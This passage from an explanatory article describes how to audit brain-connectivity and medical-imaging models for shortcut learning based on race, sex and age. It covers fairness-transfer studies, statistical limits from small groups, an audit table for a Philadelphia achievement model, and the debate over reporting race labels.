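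The experiment shows that a network can use sex as a shortcut to an Alzheimer's diagnosis, but we can learn little from such an extreme imbalance about how much networks do so in ordinary samples. A connectivity study could use milder imbalances. In the PNC, for example, researchers could draw four training samples of equal size, with correlations between race and achievement of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2, and test every model on the same people, chosen so that race and achievement are unrelated. If accuracy rose as the training correlation approached zero, that would be good evidence that the original model used race.

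### Shortcut testing and its successors

Researchers can also leave the training data alone and change how much demographic information the model encodes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) introduced this approach in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, using chest X-rays and skin photographs. They added a second output that predicted the patient's age, and adjusted the training to push the network to encode more or less information about age. Varying the strength of this adjustment produced 125 networks for each task. If networks that encode more age information also treat patients of different ages more unequally, the researchers count this as a shortcut.

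Patients with fluid around the lungs were on average only three years older than those without it. The rank correlation between the error in predicting age and the inequality between ages was −0.22, a weak sign of a shortcut. When the team widened the age gap to 11 years by removing patients, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages, it was no longer significant.

Among networks that encoded age equally well, predicting it to within about nine years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on skewed data. How well a network encoded age was therefore almost useless for predicting this difference without knowing the makeup of its training data.

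In a network that detected enlarged hearts, stronger encoding of race was associated with larger differences in error rates between Black and White patients (correlation 0.47). Some alternative networks were fairer and just as accurate.

For acne, however, the result was different. Patients with acne were 19 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and its performance varied by up to 53% per decade. But changing the encoding had no significant effect on this variation, so Brown and colleagues looked for other causes, such as acne being harder to recognise in older skin. The conclusion that age was not a shortcut is a little uncertain, because the correlation was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that was treated as evidence of a shortcut for lung fluid. They also warn that the test can mislead when some groups are small.

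Ridge regression has no internal features to adjust. The nearest equivalent would be to subtract a growing fraction of the average racial difference from each connection, retrain the model each time, and measure the change in the prediction gap between Black and White participants with the same score.

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model made fairer in one hospital stays fairer in others. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, some with methods meant to remove demographic information or give more weight to small groups, and tested them on data from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. On new patients from the Boston dataset, these methods closed gaps in missed diagnoses between demographic groups with little loss of accuracy.

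Fairness in one dataset did not reliably carry over to another. Accuracy in Boston predicted accuracy elsewhere well, but in five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic variable, the networks with smaller gaps between groups in Boston had *larger* gaps in the other data. One network trained on the Californian data shows how a gap can widen. It wrongly classified men and women as healthy about equally often in California, but in Boston that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

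On average, the networks that encoded the least demographic information had smaller fairness gaps in new hospitals than those chosen for having the smallest gaps in Boston. Yang and colleagues concluded that removing this information may be key to keeping models fair in new hospitals.

Later work has made that advice look too general. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the test data come from the same population as the training data, removing group information can't be both effective and harmless. An ideal model already doesn't use group features that add nothing to the prediction, so there is nothing to remove. Removing features that do add something lowers accuracy, since they would have helped just as much on the test data. Removal can therefore help only if the link between group features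 and the predicted outcome changes between training and use, as it may have between Yang and colleagues' hospitals.

The proof concerns ideal models with unlimited data, but real networks often encode more about the group than they need. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies saw benefits because their methods failed to remove all the group information and removed only the excess. Their own X-ray results fit this. In a network that detected fluid in the lungs, a method that left sex partly detectable cut the gap in error rates between men and women from 0.10 to 0.05.

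They also tested which constraint still holds when the outcome becomes more or less common in each group. Aligning the groups only among people with the same outcome kept the gap in error rates at 0.05 or below as the groups' outcome rates moved apart. Aligning whole groups is meant to equalize their rates of positive predictions, but the difference in those rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19. The first method should work in a new hospital only if the condition looks the same there. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) reports another correction, for age, that continued to work in two X-ray datasets as the ages of training and test patients diverged.

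None of these experiments used brain connectivity data. Their main lesson is that an audit should measure errors by group again in every new dataset, whatever correction the developers have applied.

### How small groups limit an audit

If a model's predictions correlate with the true scores at 0.20 among 100 Black participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.00 to 0.38. To calculate it, we convert the correlation to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert back. So the model could be useless for this group or better than most published connectivity models.

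Comparing two groups is harder because both estimates are uncertain. With 100 people in each group, correlations of 0.20 and 0.45 are only just significantly different. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true correlations of 0.20 and 0.30, a study would need nearly 1,400 people in each group. The HCP comparison by Li and colleagues had 101 Black participants. In samples of that size, a model can work less well for one group without the difference being significant, so an audit should report the confidence interval for the difference.

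Repeating cross-validation does not help much. It averages out the effect of any one random split, but every repetition uses the same 100 people.

Estimates are even less precise for people who belong to two small groups. In a sample of 1,000 people where 15% are Black and 10% have a psychiatric diagnosis, only about 15 will be both if the two are unrelated. With 15 people, a correlation of 0.20 has a confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.65. An auditor could estimate the model's performance for this group by adding the gap for Black participants to the gap for people with a diagnosis, but that assumes the gaps are additive, which is what testing the group separately should check. Separate tests are more feasible in X-ray research, where Yang and colleagues had 5,027 images of Black women to test on.

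Researchers often leave out very small groups. Achara and colleagues analysed only Black and White participants because there was too little data on anyone else. Such an audit can't show how the model performs for Asian or Native American patients, and auditors should state this in their report.

Measuring the correlation between predictions and race takes far fewer people than comparing accuracy between groups. With 100 participants, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.79, and a correlation of 0.11 has one of −0.09 to 0.30. An auditor could easily tell the two hypothetical achievement models apart with a sample this size, but would need a larger one to compare their accuracy between groups.

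### Auditing the Philadelphia achievement model

Orlichenko and colleagues did not set out to do a formal audit, but their two papers on the PNC cover four of the eight tests below, one of them only partly:

| Test | Done? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Link between race and achievement | Yes | Averages 13 points apart, correlation 0.40 |
| Race-only baseline | Partly | Race alone explains more than connectivity does; no model with both |
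| Encoding of race | Yes | 85% accuracy |
| Accuracy within each group | Yes, but with smaller training samples | R² of about zero in both groups |
| Correlation of predictions with race | Not reported | About 0.70 expected from a pure shortcut |
| Offset and slope by race for the whole-sample model | Not reported | Slope near zero expected from a pure shortcut |
| Transfer where the link differs | No | Only the race classifier went to a second dataset |
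| Training with a different racial balance | No | |

The completed tests are strong evidence that the model's predictions of achievement depended on the difference between racial groups. They don't show whether the model also detected a weak signal related to achievement within the groups. The two tests marked "not reported" would help answer that question, and anyone who still has the whole-sample model's predictions and the participants' race labels could run both in minutes.

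The team also split the sample by the mother's education, a rough measure of socioeconomic status. Among participants whose mothers had no more than 12 years of education, the connectivity model's RMSE was 14.1 and the null model's was 15.0, a barely significant difference (R² of about 0.12). Among those whose mothers had at least 14 years, the RMSEs were 15.0 and 15.3, and the difference was not significant. Orlichenko and colleagues conclude that socioeconomic status is a confound, though a milder one than race.

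That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Both halves of the sample presumably included Black and White participants, so the model could still have used race as a shortcut in each half. Splitting by both race and mother's education would be more informative, but some of the groups would be very small.

### Should auditors use race labels?

Most of these tests require knowing participants' race, which most neuroimaging papers don't report. *Demographic reporting across a decade of neuroimaging* found that 10% of the articles it reviewed reported participants' race and 4% reported their ethnicity.

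Some researchers would rather drop the labels altogether. Lang, Gerold and colleagues (2026) summarise their reasons in *Addressing ethical challenges in the reporting of race and ethnicity population descriptors*. Race is an imprecise stand-in for living conditions, so finding a difference between racial groups doesn't show what caused it. Attributing the difference to race can also make it look like a property of the people rather than a result of how they are treated. Neuroscience has a history of this, going back to nineteenth-century scientists who measured skulls to rank races by intelligence.

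Other researchers defend demographic labels, arguing that the labels help show whether a sample is representative and whether a finding applies to everyone. *Incorporating Dis/ability Studies and Critical Race Theory to combat systematic exclusion* goes further and argues that leaving race out hides the true extent of bias.

For an audit, the second argument is stronger. The scans would still contain racial information after the labels were deleted, so a model could keep using race and nobody could check. But the objections are a good reason to interpret audit results carefully. If a model fails within racial groups, that is evidence about the model and its training data, not evidence that Black and White people's brains differ by nature.

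The published guidance mostly concerns how to report race. Lang and colleagues reviewed 27 journals that publish neuroscience and found six different sets of guidelines. Six journals gave no guidance on race and ethnicity, and four gave it only for clinical trials. *Biological Psychiatry* follows the American Medical Association's guidelines, which require authors to report race and ethnicity or explain why they haven't. But of 61 articles on human participants that it published over about six months in 2024, 30 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry, and one complied with every part of the guidelines.

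Lang and colleagues ask every team to state why it did or didn't use race, and how it defined, collected and analysed the labels. They take no position on whether a given study should use race. They also don't want journals to impose one definition, because people understand the categories differently.

They also describe the ABCD study's guidance that self-reported race mainly reflects social and environmental experience, and that adding it as a covariate can mask the underlying confounds. A demographics baseline containing only race will absorb some of the effects of income, schooling and neighbourhood. Auditors should therefore run the baseline with and without those measures, where available, and avoid describing the result as the effect of race.

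Training a classifier to identify race is the most sensitive step, since someone could use it to infer the race of people who chose not to disclose it. Marek's team declined to build one, but they could still have run every other test in the sequence, because those tests need only the labels and the model's predictions. If the predictions track race closely, the features must contain information about race, and a separate classifier adds little.
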